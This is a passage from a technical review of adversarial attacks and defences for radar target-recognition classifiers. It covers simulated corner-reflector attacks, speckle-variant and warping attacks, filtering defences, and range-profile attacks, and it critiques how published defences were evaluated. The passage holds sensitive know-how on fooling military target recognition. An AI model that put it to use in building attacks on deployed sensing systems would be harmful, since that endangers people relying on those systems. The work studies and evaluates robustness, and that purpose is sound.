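Comparing 69.1% with the 2022 fooling rates would still not establish which attack is stronger. Lemeire and colleagues decline to make that comparison because the studies limit and render their reflectors differently. For instance, MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so the team had to choose how bright a reflector of a given size should look. They set its peak brightness to half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. The test images also included some that the classifiers had trained on.

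The attack transferred unevenly to networks the attacker had not seen. Reflectors chosen for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Most other pairs of networks gave lower rates, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool whichever network the attacker had used. The 2022 attack had transferred less well. In their 2024 study, Peng and colleagues found an average fooling rate of 26.25% on three unseen networks, which rose to 35.25% when they tuned the substitute network for transfer.

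### Which defended classifiers faced these attacks

No one has tested SAIPAS against a defended classifier. Lemeire and colleagues used it to attack five undefended networks. The on-target attack has been tested against two defences, a detector and FACTUAL, which was trained on the same attack.

The detector comes from *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*. Ye and colleagues built Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. The program draws several sets of weights, classifies the image with each, and measures how much the answers disagree:

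disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. If one draw gives T72 a probability of 1 and another gives BMP2 a probability of 1, the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both draws are evenly split between the two classes, it is 1 − 1 = 0, because the image is ambiguous but both draws give the same prediction. The detector flags images with high disagreement, on the theory that an attack pushes an image into a region where the training data did not constrain the weights.

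The method caught 66% to 86% of the attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 10% on unaltered images, and 81% to 92% at a rate of 20%. It can also highlight the pixels that most influenced the answer, which picked out 69% to 94% of the added scatterers.

At those rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose 1 image in 100 contains adversarial scatterers. Out of 10,000 images, the detector would flag at most 86 of the 100 attacked ones and 990 of the others, so about one alarm in twelve or thirteen would be correct. The on-target attack is also designed only to fool the classifier, while an adaptive attacker would look for reflectors that keep the disagreement low as well.

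The scatterer-trained AConvNet of 2022 still provides the clearest evidence that adversarial training helps against reflectors, because its figures come from an attack computed on the defended network and the study includes an undefended network for comparison.

### Simulated reflectors and real radars

Every number in this section comes from simulated reflectors, which a program added to real measured chips of the vehicles. Peng and colleagues left real-world tests to future work. Lemeire and colleagues state in their paper, revised in October 2026, that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system.

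The model that Lemeire and colleagues use for a corner reflector agrees closely with measurements of such reflectors on their own, but nobody has checked the combination of reflector and vehicle experimentally. The simulations leave out echoes that bounce between the two. They also ignore that the hull may block the radar's view of a reflector, which would weaken the attack from some directions. Finally, they assume exact positions, a perfectly known flight path and a vehicle that never moves relative to its surroundings.

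The bounces could matter a good deal, as echoes between vehicle and ground did in the simulated training images of Camus and colleagues. A network trained on simulated scatterers might learn to discount bright spots that differ slightly from those real reflectors produce. Testing this would require radar images of the same vehicle from the same directions, with and without a known reflector. Comparing the measured change with the simulated one would test the echo model, and running both sets of images through a scatterer-trained network would show whether its protection extends to real reflectors.

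## Speckle-based attacks and filtering defences

A vehicle covers only a small part of an MSTAR chip, and most of the rest is speckled ground. Speckle changes many of those pixels by far more than a typical perturbation budget allows, so an attacker can hide small changes in the speckle. Some developers try to remove the attack by filtering each image before classifying it.

### How much speckle varies

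On open ground, the echoes that interfere within a resolution cell arrive with unrelated phases. Their total is a complex number whose real and imaginary parts each approximately follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation, σ. The pixel's amplitude is the length of that number, which follows a Rayleigh distribution:

mean = σ√(π/2) ≈ 1.25σ

standard deviation = σ√(2 − π/2) ≈ 0.66σ

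The standard deviation is therefore √(4/π − 1) ≈ 0.52 of the mean for any σ. If one field returns twice the amplitude of another, its speckle is also twice as large. Radar researchers call such noise multiplicative. *Virtual SAR* (2020) writes the observed image as J = ηI, where I is the speckle-free image and η is a random factor. It then rewrites this as J = I + (η − 1)I, where the second term is the speckle and grows with the signal.

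The 0.52 applies to single-look images. Averaging the amplitudes of four independent looks would halve it to 0.26.

A perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is the same for every pixel. The table compares it with speckle on a chip whose pixels are proportional to amplitude:

| Average brightness of the ground | Standard deviation of speckle | Budget compared with speckle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | one fifth |
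| 0.06 | 0.03 | equal |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | three times |

This contrast disappears if the developer first takes the logarithm of the image, which turns multiplicative speckle into additive noise. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) models this noise with a log-Rayleigh distribution, whose standard deviation is about 5.6 decibels at every brightness. If 40 decibels map onto the range from 0 to 1, the standard deviation becomes 0.14, so a budget of 8/255 is a little over a fifth of it everywhere in the image.

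### What "imperceptible" means on a speckled image

An attack that moves every pixel up or down by 0.031 would raise the standard deviation of the pixels only from 0.157 to about 0.160 on ground with an average brightness of 0.30, and nobody would see the change. In an area with an average of 0.02, such as some vehicle shadows, the attack would raise the standard deviation from 0.010 to about 0.033, or somewhat less because pixels cannot go below zero. That area would still look black on an ordinary display, but a logarithmic display would show the change clearly.

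An adversarial change that a person cannot see may still differ from speckle. The window function and zero-padding spread each echo over several pixels, so speckle forms grains in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. PGD can raise one pixel and lower the next, and a simple statistical check might detect this pattern.

Published similarity scores for the same type of attack differ too much to establish how visible it is. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, report a structural similarity of 0.96 on MSTAR for a momentum version of FGSM with a budget of 0.06, where identical images would score 1. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.44 for the same type of attack, although its other figures imply a typical change of only about 0.03 per pixel. The two teams may have scaled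 their pixels differently. Wan and colleagues also calculate the score from the mean and spread of the whole image, whereas the usual method compares small windows and is therefore more sensitive to changes in dark areas.

### Why vehicle echoes behave differently

The Rayleigh distribution applies only where no single reflector dominates. On a vehicle, a corner between metal plates can return one strong, steady echo, which the weaker echoes around it alter only slightly. If the strong echo has an amplitude of 0.90 and the weak ones alone would average 0.10, the combined amplitude has a standard deviation of about 0.08. That is 9% of its mean, compared with 52% for a Rayleigh distribution. A stronger echo from the corner would not increase the standard deviation.

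Bright points on a vehicle change a lot as the viewing angle changes, because a corner turns away from the radar or two scattering centres interfere. These changes depend on the vehicle's shape, so multiplying the whole chip by random speckle imitates them poorly.

### The Speckle-Variant Attack

A transfer attack can fail if its perturbation relies on how the substitute network responds to the particular speckle in one chip. In *Speckle-Variant Attack*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) filter the image and alter its speckle while computing the perturbation, so that it has to work with more than one speckle pattern. The filter is differentiable, so the gradient can pass back through it to the original pixels.

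The attack uses altered speckle to help choose the perturbation, which is still a change to individual pixels under an l∞ limit. Despite the attack's name, the result need not resemble speckle. The change can also be large. The command Peng and colleagues provide for reproducing their results uses a budget of 48/255, or 0.19, which is six times the usual 8/255 and larger than the standard deviation of speckle on ground with an average brightness of 0.30.

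Their code comes with a warning that some substitute networks, such as DenseNet121, overfit so severely that altering the speckle also changes the loss, which can spoil the results of this attack and two rival methods. This suggests that some networks learn the speckle of their training chips as well as the vehicles. *SAR-AE-SFP* reaches a similar view from how its attacks transfer between networks, but calls that evidence indirect.

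Wan and colleagues measured how much speckle randomisation helps a transfer attack. At each step, their program has a 50% chance of altering the image before it computes the gradient:

1. A Lee filter replaces each pixel x with x̄ + b(x − x̄), where x̄ is an average and b is a weight. In standard Lee filters, x̄ is the local average and b is small on uniform ground, where the filter smooths heavily, but close to 1 near strong edges.
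2. The program multiplies the filtered image by fresh random speckle from a truncated exponential distribution. (Single-look speckle follows an exponential distribution when pixels record intensity, the square of amplitude.)

They attacked ten undefended networks on MSTAR with a perturbation budget of 0.06, computing the perturbations for each network on the other nine. The basic momentum attack fooled the unseen network 54.4% of the time on average. Two improvements to the search raised this to 71.9%, and adding speckle randomisation raised it to 77.2%. The speckle step helped against all ten networks, by 1.7 to 10.4 points, but contributed less than the search improvements. Peng and colleagues' 2024 study reported a best average transfer rate of about 80% with a similar budget, but on a different dataset and with substitutes trained on measured images.

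On FUSAR-Ship, speckle randomisation raised the average across five networks from 64.5% to 74.0%. More than half of that gain came from one network, and the test set has only 86 images.

Other transfer attacks suppress speckle instead of randomising it. Lemeire and colleagues describe one that removes speckle and perturbs the more robust features that remain. Kim, Han and colleagues warn that perturbing only the vehicle can also overfit to the substitute network.

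Nobody seems to have trained a classifier against the Speckle-Variant Attack or tested the attack on a defended classifier. In their 2023 review, Gao and colleagues list nine radar defences and the attacks used to test each, and this attack is not among those used. Wan and colleagues write that retraining on adversarial examples would make classifiers more robust, but they attacked only undefended networks.

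However, ordinary adversarial training should help. PGD at 8/255 searches a set of perturbations that includes every one the speckle attack can produce at 8/255, so a classifier that is correct for every permitted change at that budget also withstands the speckle attack. The white-box results of the ARMOR networks therefore suggest reasonable protection at 8/255. They provide little evidence about 48/255, since the adversarially trained networks of Chen and colleagues lost almost all their robustness at three times their training budget.

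### Random speckle and chosen speckle

Developers often vary the speckle in training images so that a classifier does not depend on it. *Speckle-Noise-Invariant Convolutional Neural Network for SAR Target Recognition* removes speckle from each image with an improved Lee sigma filter and adds new random speckle to make training images. An extra loss term penalises the network when its features change with the noise. This term resembles the second term of the TRADES loss, except that the speckle is random rather than chosen to change the output as much as possible.

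Related methods have the same aim of improving accuracy on ordinary images:

- *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, describes networks trained with added speckle, shifted targets and varied poses, and reports that such additions improve classification.
- *Soft Segmented Randomization* adds Gaussian noise to simulated images, whose ground speckle varies less than in measured ones. Without the noise, the network might learn the simulated ground.
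- *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* removes speckle instead of adding noise. One of its two networks, the teacher, sees a despeckled image, and training encourages similar features for the different versions.

A classifier that resists random speckle may still be vulnerable to much smaller changes chosen by an attacker. For the same linear classifier, with 16,384 weights of size 0.001, and a chip with a uniform average brightness of 0.30, speckle has a standard deviation of about 0.157 per pixel. If it were independent between pixels, it would move the score by about 0.157 × 0.001 × √16,384 ≈ 0.02 (one standard deviation). A chosen change of 0.031 per pixel moves the score by 0.51, about 25 times as far, although each pixel changes by only a fifth as much. Neighbouring pixels in a real chip are correlated, so the exact ratio would differ.

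To train against chosen speckle, a developer could let the attacker choose the multiplier ηᵢ for each pixel within a limit ρ:

max over 1/(1 + ρ) ≤ ηᵢ ≤ 1 + ρ of L(θ, η·x, y)

Taking logarithms turns this multiplicative limit into an ordinary l∞ limit of log(1 + ρ), so PGD training on log-scaled chips already trains against multiplicative changes chosen by an attacker. A limit of one standard deviation of speckle would let the attacker raise or lower each amplitude by a factor of up to 1.9. On the 40-decibel scale, that is a budget of about 36/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

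No published SAR experiment appears to train against multiplicative changes of that size, or to compare the two kinds of budget on the same network. A single wide limit would be unrealistic, because it would let the attacker nearly double the brightness of the vehicle's strongest echoes, which naturally vary much less than the ground. A better test would allow large changes on the ground and small ones on strong echoes, and would require neighbouring pixels to change together, as they do in real speckle.

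To create a chosen speckle pattern in a real scene, an attacker would have to control the small reflectors in thousands of resolution cells. In their 2022 paper on scatterers, Peng and colleagues concede that earlier attacks under pixel-wise limits, including their own speckle attack, are less relevant to SAR imaging.

### How SGCIF-VAE discards information

*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (February 2026) tries to remove the attack instead of training the classifier to withstand it. Its filter, SGCIF-VAE, is based on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a short list of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a sample of z. A standard variational autoencoder minimises

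reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The second term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed one, p(z). Storing more detail about the image generally increases this term, so the encoder keeps only details that improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh this increase.

A standard autoencoder might use much of that capacity to encode the ground, which fills most of the chip. SGCIF-VAE is designed to keep the information that identifies the vehicle. It uses strong scattering points to guide the extraction of topological features, which describe structure and, according to the paper, are more stable under attack than visual features. During training, one loss separates class-relevant information from the rest. An information bottleneck, which limits what the compressed representation retains, makes the irrelevant information easier to filter out. A weighting step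 then restores spatial structure in the rebuilt image.

Discarding class-irrelevant information should remove much of the speckle and any perturbation that looks like it. But an adversarial perturbation is relevant to the class, since the attacker chooses it to change the classifier's answer. The filter relies on strong scattering points to distinguish real evidence of a T72 from false evidence of a BMP2. Faint changes spread over all pixels may not disturb those points much, but an added reflector creates a new strong point, which the filter might preserve or even give more weight. The abstract mentions no test with added reflectors.

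On MSTAR, the reported accuracy is over 90% under weak perturbations and above 60% under stronger ones. The abstract does not define weak and strong or establish whether the attack's gradients passed through the autoencoder. If the attack targeted only the classifier behind the filter, an accuracy just above 60% would be weak evidence for the defence, since the ARMOR networks kept 75% to 84% under a white-box attack at 8/255 with no filter. If the gradients passed through the whole system and the stronger perturbations were well above 8/255, the same figure could be an improvement on adversarial training.

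A full test would be practical because the encoder and decoder are neural networks, so PGD can run through both. The encoding is random, so the attack would average over several samples of z. If the program picks scattering points with a hard threshold, the attacker would need an approximate gradient for that step only.

### Despeckling, JPEG and diffusion filters

A simple averaging filter shows why a test of the defence has to use an attack computed through the filter. Suppose the filter replaces each pixel with the mean of a 7 × 7 window. If an attacker ignores the filter and changes the 49 pixels by ±0.031 in unrelated directions, the changes mostly cancel, leaving about 0.031/7 ≈ 0.004. An attacker who includes the filter in the gradient can change all 49 pixels in the same direction, so the full 0.031 remains. The filter still restricts the attacker to smoother patterns, which may be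 a real benefit, but testing against an attacker who ignores the filter greatly exaggerates it.

Zhang and colleagues tested an input filter and adversarial training on the same type of network, a ResNet trained on MSTAR. The filter was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Their own attack, SRAW, warps the image smoothly instead of adding a perturbation. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on images that the network had classified correctly:

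| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.51% | 61.38% | 45.73% |
| PGD | 79.13% | 46.24% | 48.33% |
| SRAW | 81.73% | 78.60% | 62.95% |

Adversarial training reduced the success of all three attacks (FGSM, PGD and SRAW) by at least 18 points, while JPEG compression reduced the success of SRAW's smooth warp by only about three. Compression looks slightly better than adversarial training against PGD alone, but FGSM beats PGD by 15 points on compressed images, which suggests the test may be flawed. The attacks were probably generated without accounting for the compression, which then removed PGD's finely tuned pattern. The paper does not specify how the attacks handled compression.

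The evidence for despeckling as a defence is even thinner. The 2020 survey describes a neural network that despeckles every image before classification, but it was meant to reduce the effect of natural speckle, not to resist an attacker. Training such a network is difficult because a real radar image has no speckle-free version to compare it with. *Virtual SAR* avoids this problem by adding artificial speckle to 31,500 images from an existing dataset of aerial scenes. A despeckler trained that way has learned to remove random noise, and an attacker can look for changes that it leaves in place or amplifies. *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (2024) deals with attacks on the despeckler and adds a smoothing stage to make it more stable. That work concerns the quality of the cleaned image and does not show whether a classifier that uses the image would be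 safer.

Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds a little noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to clean it. A developer can put such a filter in front of an existing classifier without knowing what attack to expect. However, DiffPure's robust accuracy on photographs fell sharply once attackers computed gradients through it. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the idea to remote sensing, with one filter intended to handle several kinds of attack. Success against attacks designed without regard to the filter would not show that it resists an attack designed to defeat it.

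On SAR chips, a diffusion filter would probably learn to reproduce speckle, because every training image contains it. The filter would also have to add enough noise to hide the perturbation without losing the vehicle's weaker echoes. Gao and colleagues consider input-level defences simple to use but note that they reduce clean accuracy.

A developer could also combine a filter with adversarial training by computing the inner attack through the filter at every training step. The network would then learn to withstand the smooth changes the filter lets through. None of these SAR filtering studies reports such an experiment.

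## New attacks tried on defended classifiers in 2026

Almost every SAR result so far comes from developers who tested their own defence. For photographs, outsiders have repeated such tests on a large scale. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 published defences, and eight of the 49 models that involve no randomness scored more than 30 points below their original figures. Radar has no comparable study. The closest substitutes are papers that introduce a new attack and also test it on defences, two of which came out in 2026. Attack developers usually build the defended classifier themselves and have little reason to tune it well, so the results depend as much on the strength of that classifier as on the strength of the attack.

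### SRAW, an attack that bends the image

SRAW (space-reweighted adversarial warping), which Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, slightly warps the image by moving its contents, whereas most digital attacks add a small number to each pixel. The attacker must be able to edit the finished image and, for the white-box form, must have the network's gradients. The attack limits how far any part of the image may move, and the limit is tighter on the vehicle than on the ground around it.

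The looser limit reflects Zhang and colleagues' claim that SAR classifiers rely too heavily on the background. They therefore expect warping the ground to cause many misclassifications while the vehicle still looks normal. They cite earlier studies and heat maps in which a network's attention falls mostly on the ground. Shaya's test with the vehicle blanked out also supports the claim. The attack's success does not by itself prove it, because SRAW warps the vehicle too. Warping only the ground, and then only the vehicle, would separate the two effects.

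On five undefended networks with clean accuracies between 96.22% and 99.65%, SRAW turned an average of 78.35% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 74.26% for PGD. On the ResNet later used in the tests of defences, SRAW's rate was 81.73%, which cut accuracy from 98.26% to about 18%. The warp also transferred to networks the attacker had not used, lowering their accuracy by an average of 73.33 points.

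SRAW's lead over PGD may be partly due to a poorly configured PGD. FGSM takes a single step, yet it beat PGD on two of the five networks (79.11% against 78.06% on VGG, and 83.48% against 81.87% on ResNeXt). The paper does not state its pixel budget, but the average distortion implies a budget of at least 0.027, or about 7/255. Chen and colleagues found that PGD had its full effect on undefended MSTAR networks by 3/255, so a budget of 7/255 should have left very few answers correct, but about a quarter were still correct. Different pixel scaling might explain some of this gap, but not FGSM's better results.

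### Why a pixel budget does not cover a warp

When a warp moves part of an image by a distance d, each pixel there changes by roughly

slope × d

where the slope is the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Near a strong scattering centre, brightness might change by 0.3 from one pixel to the next. A budget of 8/255, or 0.031, then covers a shift of only a tenth of a pixel. Moving the same point by a whole pixel changes some values by about ten times the budget.

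Brightness also changes sharply from pixel to pixel on speckled ground. On ground with an average brightness of 0.30, speckle has a standard deviation of about 0.157. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard deviation of 0.157. A one-pixel shift therefore typically changes the brightness of a ground pixel by about five times the budget, though to a person it would look like the same kind of ground.

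Adversarial training under a limit of 8/255 never exposes the network to changes this large, though it includes many patterns that no smooth warp can produce, such as a pixel that brightens while its neighbour darkens. The two kinds of change overlap only for very slight warps, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

SRAW's own figures suggest that it goes beyond 8/255. Zhang and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.09 decibels for the warped images they made on VGG. With pixels from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a root-mean-square change of

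10^(−30.09/20) ≈ 0.0313

which is almost exactly 8/255. For the warp to stay within 8/255, nearly every pixel would have to change by the full amount. A warp changes flat areas very little and bright edges a lot, so some pixels must have gone well over.

A network trained at 8/255 can therefore fail against SRAW and still perform as its developers claimed. Wickramasinghe and colleagues, for instance, define adversarial robustness as accuracy against PGD under a specified budget. A successful warp attack does not disprove such a claim, but it can show that the claim covers less than an operator needs.

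### Three defences against SRAW

Zhang and colleagues tried randomised smoothing, JPEG compression and adversarial training as defences for the ResNet. The table shows how often SRAW succeeded on images that the network had classified correctly, and the share of correct classifications that remained correct after the attack.

| Defence | SRAW success | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|
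| None | 81.73% | 18.27% |
| Randomised smoothing | 79.65% | 20.35% |
| JPEG compression | 78.60% | 21.40% |
| Adversarial training | 62.95% | 37.05% |

Accuracy over all test images would be lower than the figures in the last column, because each defended network also misclassifies some clean images. The paper does not report accuracy on clean images. If the adversarially trained network scored 95% on them, its accuracy under SRAW was about 35%.

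Smoothing and compression made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues split MSTAR at random, with three training images for every test image, which would leave about 1,300 test images from the usual 5,172. With a test set of that size, the sampling error on the difference between two of these success rates is about three points, as large as either gain.

Adversarial training cut SRAW's success by 19 points and PGD's by 31, so about 60% of the protection carried over to an attack that the training had not included. That is more than the argument about budgets might suggest. Chen and colleagues' relevance maps may explain why. Their adversarially trained networks relied less on the background, where SRAW bends the image most.

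The defended network was fairly weak, however. PGD, the attack that adversarial training is meant to resist, still overturned 48.33% of its correct answers, leaving about 52%. The three ARMOR networks kept between 78% and 88% of theirs under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. Differences in scaling and budget could explain part of this gap, but the random split should have made robustness easier, since it puts chips from the same depression angle and nearly the same direction into both training and testing. A better-trained network might also resist the warp better.

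The paper also does not establish that the attack was adaptive. Running SRAW with the adversarially trained network's own gradients would be enough for that defence, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they did this or reused warps made on the undefended ResNet. If they reused warps, a direct attack would probably push survival below 37%. The other two defences failed so badly that adapting the attack to them could hardly change the conclusion. The warp also lies far outside smoothing's guarantee, because its l2 size is about that of changing every pixel by 8/255.

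SRAW has no known physical counterpart. Shifting scattering centres relative to one another in the image would correspond to a vehicle of a slightly different shape, and no one can reshape the surrounding ground to match the warp. Zhang and colleagues leave physical feasibility to future work. A developer who takes the threat seriously could still use the warp as the inner attack during training, since the search is differentiable.

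### Balancing error against visibility

In *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (*Journal of Radars*, April 2026), Su, Quan and colleagues look for the best compromise between a perturbation's effect and its visibility. A stronger perturbation causes more errors but is easier to notice. They measure visibility with LPIPS, a score that compares two images through the features of a neural network and is 0 when the images are identical.

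The attacker does not have the target classifier, so it computes perturbations on several substitute networks at once and hopes that they transfer. The attacker gets 2,782 MSTAR images and the target gets a separate 2,776. Across different combinations of networks, the attack reduced the targets' average accuracy to 8.96%, which is on average 2.25 points lower than with other methods.

A search then produces a set of compromises, each of which can lower the attacked classifier's accuracy further only by making the perturbation more visible. Su and colleagues choose the one at which YOLOv10, a network that locates objects in images, begins to detect the perturbation. At that point, the perturbation factor is 0.031, the classifier's accuracy is 28.81% and LPIPS is 0.407.

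### The six "defence strategies"

According to the abstract, these settings still mislead the classifier under six defence strategies. But the six strategies listed in the results table, FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, PGD and VT, are all attacks. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM each add a different form of momentum, and VT (variance tuning) steadies the gradient.

A second table gives the best compromise for YOLOv10 and two other detection networks, Faster R-CNN and DETR. Sorting both sets of results by perturbation factor shows how they are related:

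| Label | Listed as | Perturbation factor | Accuracy | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 0.0452 | 12.37% | 0.570 |
| FGSM | Defence strategy | 0.0369 | 19.90% | 0.469 |
| I-FGSM | Defence strategy | 0.0342 | 23.25% | 0.444 |
| MI-FGSM | Defence strategy | 0.0338 | 24.05% | 0.439 |
| NI-FGSM | Defence strategy | 0.0330 | 25.19% | 0.431 |
| DETR | Detector | 0.0330 | 25.19% | 0.431 |
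| PGD | Defence strategy | 0.0315 | 27.41% | 0.416 |
| VT | Defence strategy | 0.0310 | 28.81% | 0.407 |
| YOLOv10 | Detector | 0.0310 | 28.81% | 0.407 |

The six strategies are probably not classifiers hardened by adversarial training. Hardened classifiers should each respond to the attack differently, but accuracy rises steadily as the factor falls, without exception. Two of the strategies, including the one that gives the headline result, also have exactly the same figures as a detector's row, and a hardened classifier is very unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy as the original.

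The nine rows therefore look like points on a single curve for the same undefended classifier. The most likely explanation is that each "defence" is a detector prepared with examples of the named attack, and that the factor is the value at which the detector begins to notice the new perturbation. If so, a detector prepared with FGSM examples allows a factor of up to 0.0369, which leaves the classifier 19.90% accurate. One prepared with VT examples limits the factor to 0.0310, which raises accuracy by about nine percentage points to 28.81%, though the classifier still gets 71% of the images wrong.

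This would be a finding about detection, but it provides no evidence about adversarial training. The detectors are also hard to judge without their false-alarm rates. Su and colleagues adapted the attack to the detector only by capping its strength at the point where the detector begins to respond. A fully adaptive attacker would also shape the perturbation to avoid detection, and might then be able to use a larger one.

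No classifier in the table seems to have had a training budget that the attack could exceed. The factor of 0.031 is close to 8/255, however. If it is a per-pixel limit on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack stays within the range in which the ARMOR networks kept 75% to 84% accuracy under white-box PGD. A transfer attack in that range should do much less damage to them than it did to Su and colleagues' targets, but this is a rough prediction that nobody has tested.

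### Independent re-evaluations

No outside group appears to have published a test of an existing SAR defence that attacks the developers' trained classifier, or a faithful rebuild of it, with methods designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues ran such tests on thirteen defences for photograph classifiers.

The nearest radar equivalent is a comparison by Brignac and colleagues, who tested randomised smoothing, a general method not built for SAR, alongside their own defence. Their tests included PGD and the on-target scatterer attack. With the smallest noise, σ = 0.002, smoothing kept 62.91% accuracy against one scatterer, 33.82% against two and 27.64% against three, compared with a listed 59.19%, 33.54% and 30.51% for the undefended classifier.

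Those two sets of figures probably have different denominators. The paper describes 500 test chips, but nearly all the smoothing percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 550, and the undefended classifier's percentages under attack correspond to whole numbers out of 495. The undefended classifier's clean accuracy is 90.00%, and 495 is 90% of 550, so its figures under attack seem to cover only images it had classified correctly. Over all 550 images, they would be 53.3%, 30.2% and 27.5%. Smoothing would then lead by almost ten points against one scatterer and be level against three. It also leads by more than nine points on clean images, which is odd for such faint noise and suggests that the two set-ups differ in some other way.

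The test was not a fair trial of smoothing, because the classifier had probably not been trained on noisy images. The scatterers were also far too large for smoothing to certify robustness against them here. Peng and colleagues' single scatterer had an l2 size of about 2.9, while smoothing with 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.002 can certify a radius of at most about 0.003 (at 99.9% confidence).

Brignac and colleagues' own defence, using ten generated views per image, scored 90.90%, 88.00% and 85.63% against one, two and three on-target scatterers. These results are promising for a defence that doesn't require retraining the classifier, but the attacks did not account for the view generator. Independent testers would have to search for reflectors whose effect survives the change of view.

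Developers' own tests do not fill the gap. In the 2023 review by Gao and colleagues, one MSTAR defence had been tested only against DeepFool, and another only against FGSM and PGD. An input-level defence evaluated on MSTAR and OpenSARShip had been tested against a much wider set of attacks, including Square Attack and HopSkipJump, which do not use gradients. Masked gradients are therefore a less likely explanation for its results, but a general gradient-free attack does not replace one designed around the defence.

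## Adversarial training for range-profile classifiers

Range-profile classifiers have far fewer published defences than SAR classifiers. When Gao and colleagues completed their review in July 2023, nobody had proposed a defence for high-resolution range profiles (HRRPs). At least two have appeared since, in August 2023 and March 2026, and both build on adversarial training. The methods come from image research, but a range profile differs from an image in ways that affect both the attacker and the developer.

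### From bandwidth to range cells

A radar can separate two echoes along its line of sight if the reflectors are at least c/(2B) apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. For a bandwidth of 400 MHz, that distance is

3 × 10⁸ / (2 × 4 × 10⁸) = 0.375 m

An aircraft 36 m long, seen nose-on, therefore covers 36/0.375 = 96 range cells. The example profiles in the review by Gao and colleagues have about 250 cells, so well over half of this aircraft's profile would contain only noise.

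An attacker can change only 96 values in a range profile, compared with 16,384 pixels in an MSTAR chip. Against a linear classifier, this reduces the advantage of a chosen change over a random one from a factor of 128 to about 10. Having fewer inputs doesn't make a range-profile classifier safer overall, because each input usually affects the decision more, so changing a single cell can have a larger effect.

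By the square-root rule of Schmidt and colleagues, robustness may also require less extra training data.

### Viewing angle, shift and strength

Gao and colleagues list three sensitivities of range profiles: to the target's orientation, to its position in the range window and to the overall strength of the echo. The first follows from how echoes add up. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, model a target as a set of scattering centres with strengths Aₖ at distances Rₖ. Up to a constant, the signal at time t is

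y(t) = Σ Aₖ · sinc(πB(t − 2Rₖ/c)) · exp(−j·4πf₀Rₖ/c)

where f₀ is the radar's carrier frequency, and the profile is usually the magnitude of y. The sinc term puts a peak at the right distance. The last term is the phase of the returning wave, and it decides whether two echoes in the same cell reinforce each other or cancel.

At 3 GHz, the wavelength is 10 cm. If two equally strong scattering centres on an aircraft lie 10 m apart across the line of sight, at the same distance from the radar, their echoes reinforce each other. When the aircraft turns by 0.14°, one centre becomes 2.5 cm farther away than the other. The wave covers this extra distance twice, which makes half a wavelength, so the echoes cancel and a strong peak disappears from the profile. After a turn of about 1.4°, a wingtip 15 m from the centre line has also moved by a full range cell. *HRRP feature extraction and recognition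 method of radar ground target* (2019) also describes profiles as changing dramatically within a small angle.

A normal change of angle can alter some cells of a range profile by far more than a typical perturbation budget. An attacker who computes a perturbation for one profile therefore cannot count on it working a moment later, and a network that is robust within the budget may still fail at an angle missing from its training data.

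The second sensitivity is to shift. An aircraft flying towards the radar at 200 m/s crosses a 0.375 m cell in about 2 milliseconds. Developers often compensate by aligning the profiles by their centres of gravity, but an attacker can also exploit this step. An added echo with a tenth of the target's energy, 48 cells from the centre, would move the centre of gravity by about four cells and shift the whole profile with it. Robustness tests should therefore apply the attack before alignment.

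Doubling the distance to a target cuts the received amplitude to a quarter, so developers usually scale each profile to remove this effect, for example by dividing it by its l2 norm. If 96 cells then share the energy equally, each has a value of about 0.10, and a budget of 8/255 allows that value to change by almost a third. If an attacker adds a pulse of amplitude 0.5 to an empty cell, rescaling the profile lowers all the other cells by about 11%.

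### Attacks on range profiles

The earliest of the four HRRP attack studies in the review is *Robust Attack on Deep Learning Based Radar HRRP Target Recognition* (2019), in which Yuan, Wan and Chen modified FGSM so that the perturbation would still work if its position or strength was slightly off. In their example, a network mistakes an Antonov An-26 transport for a Yakovlev Yak-42 airliner after small changes to every range cell.

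Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, developed four algorithms. Two of them compute a separate perturbation for each profile, one to cause any error and the other to produce a particular wrong class. The other two compute universal perturbations, each a single fixed change meant to work on many profiles:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

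A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker chooses for the whole dataset, whereas the inner attack in adversarial training chooses a new δ for every example. Huang and colleagues built two universal perturbations, one by combining several individual perturbations and the other by scaling up a single one. They found that universal perturbations transferred between networks and that adversarial changes did more harm than random noise. The abstract gives no success rates.

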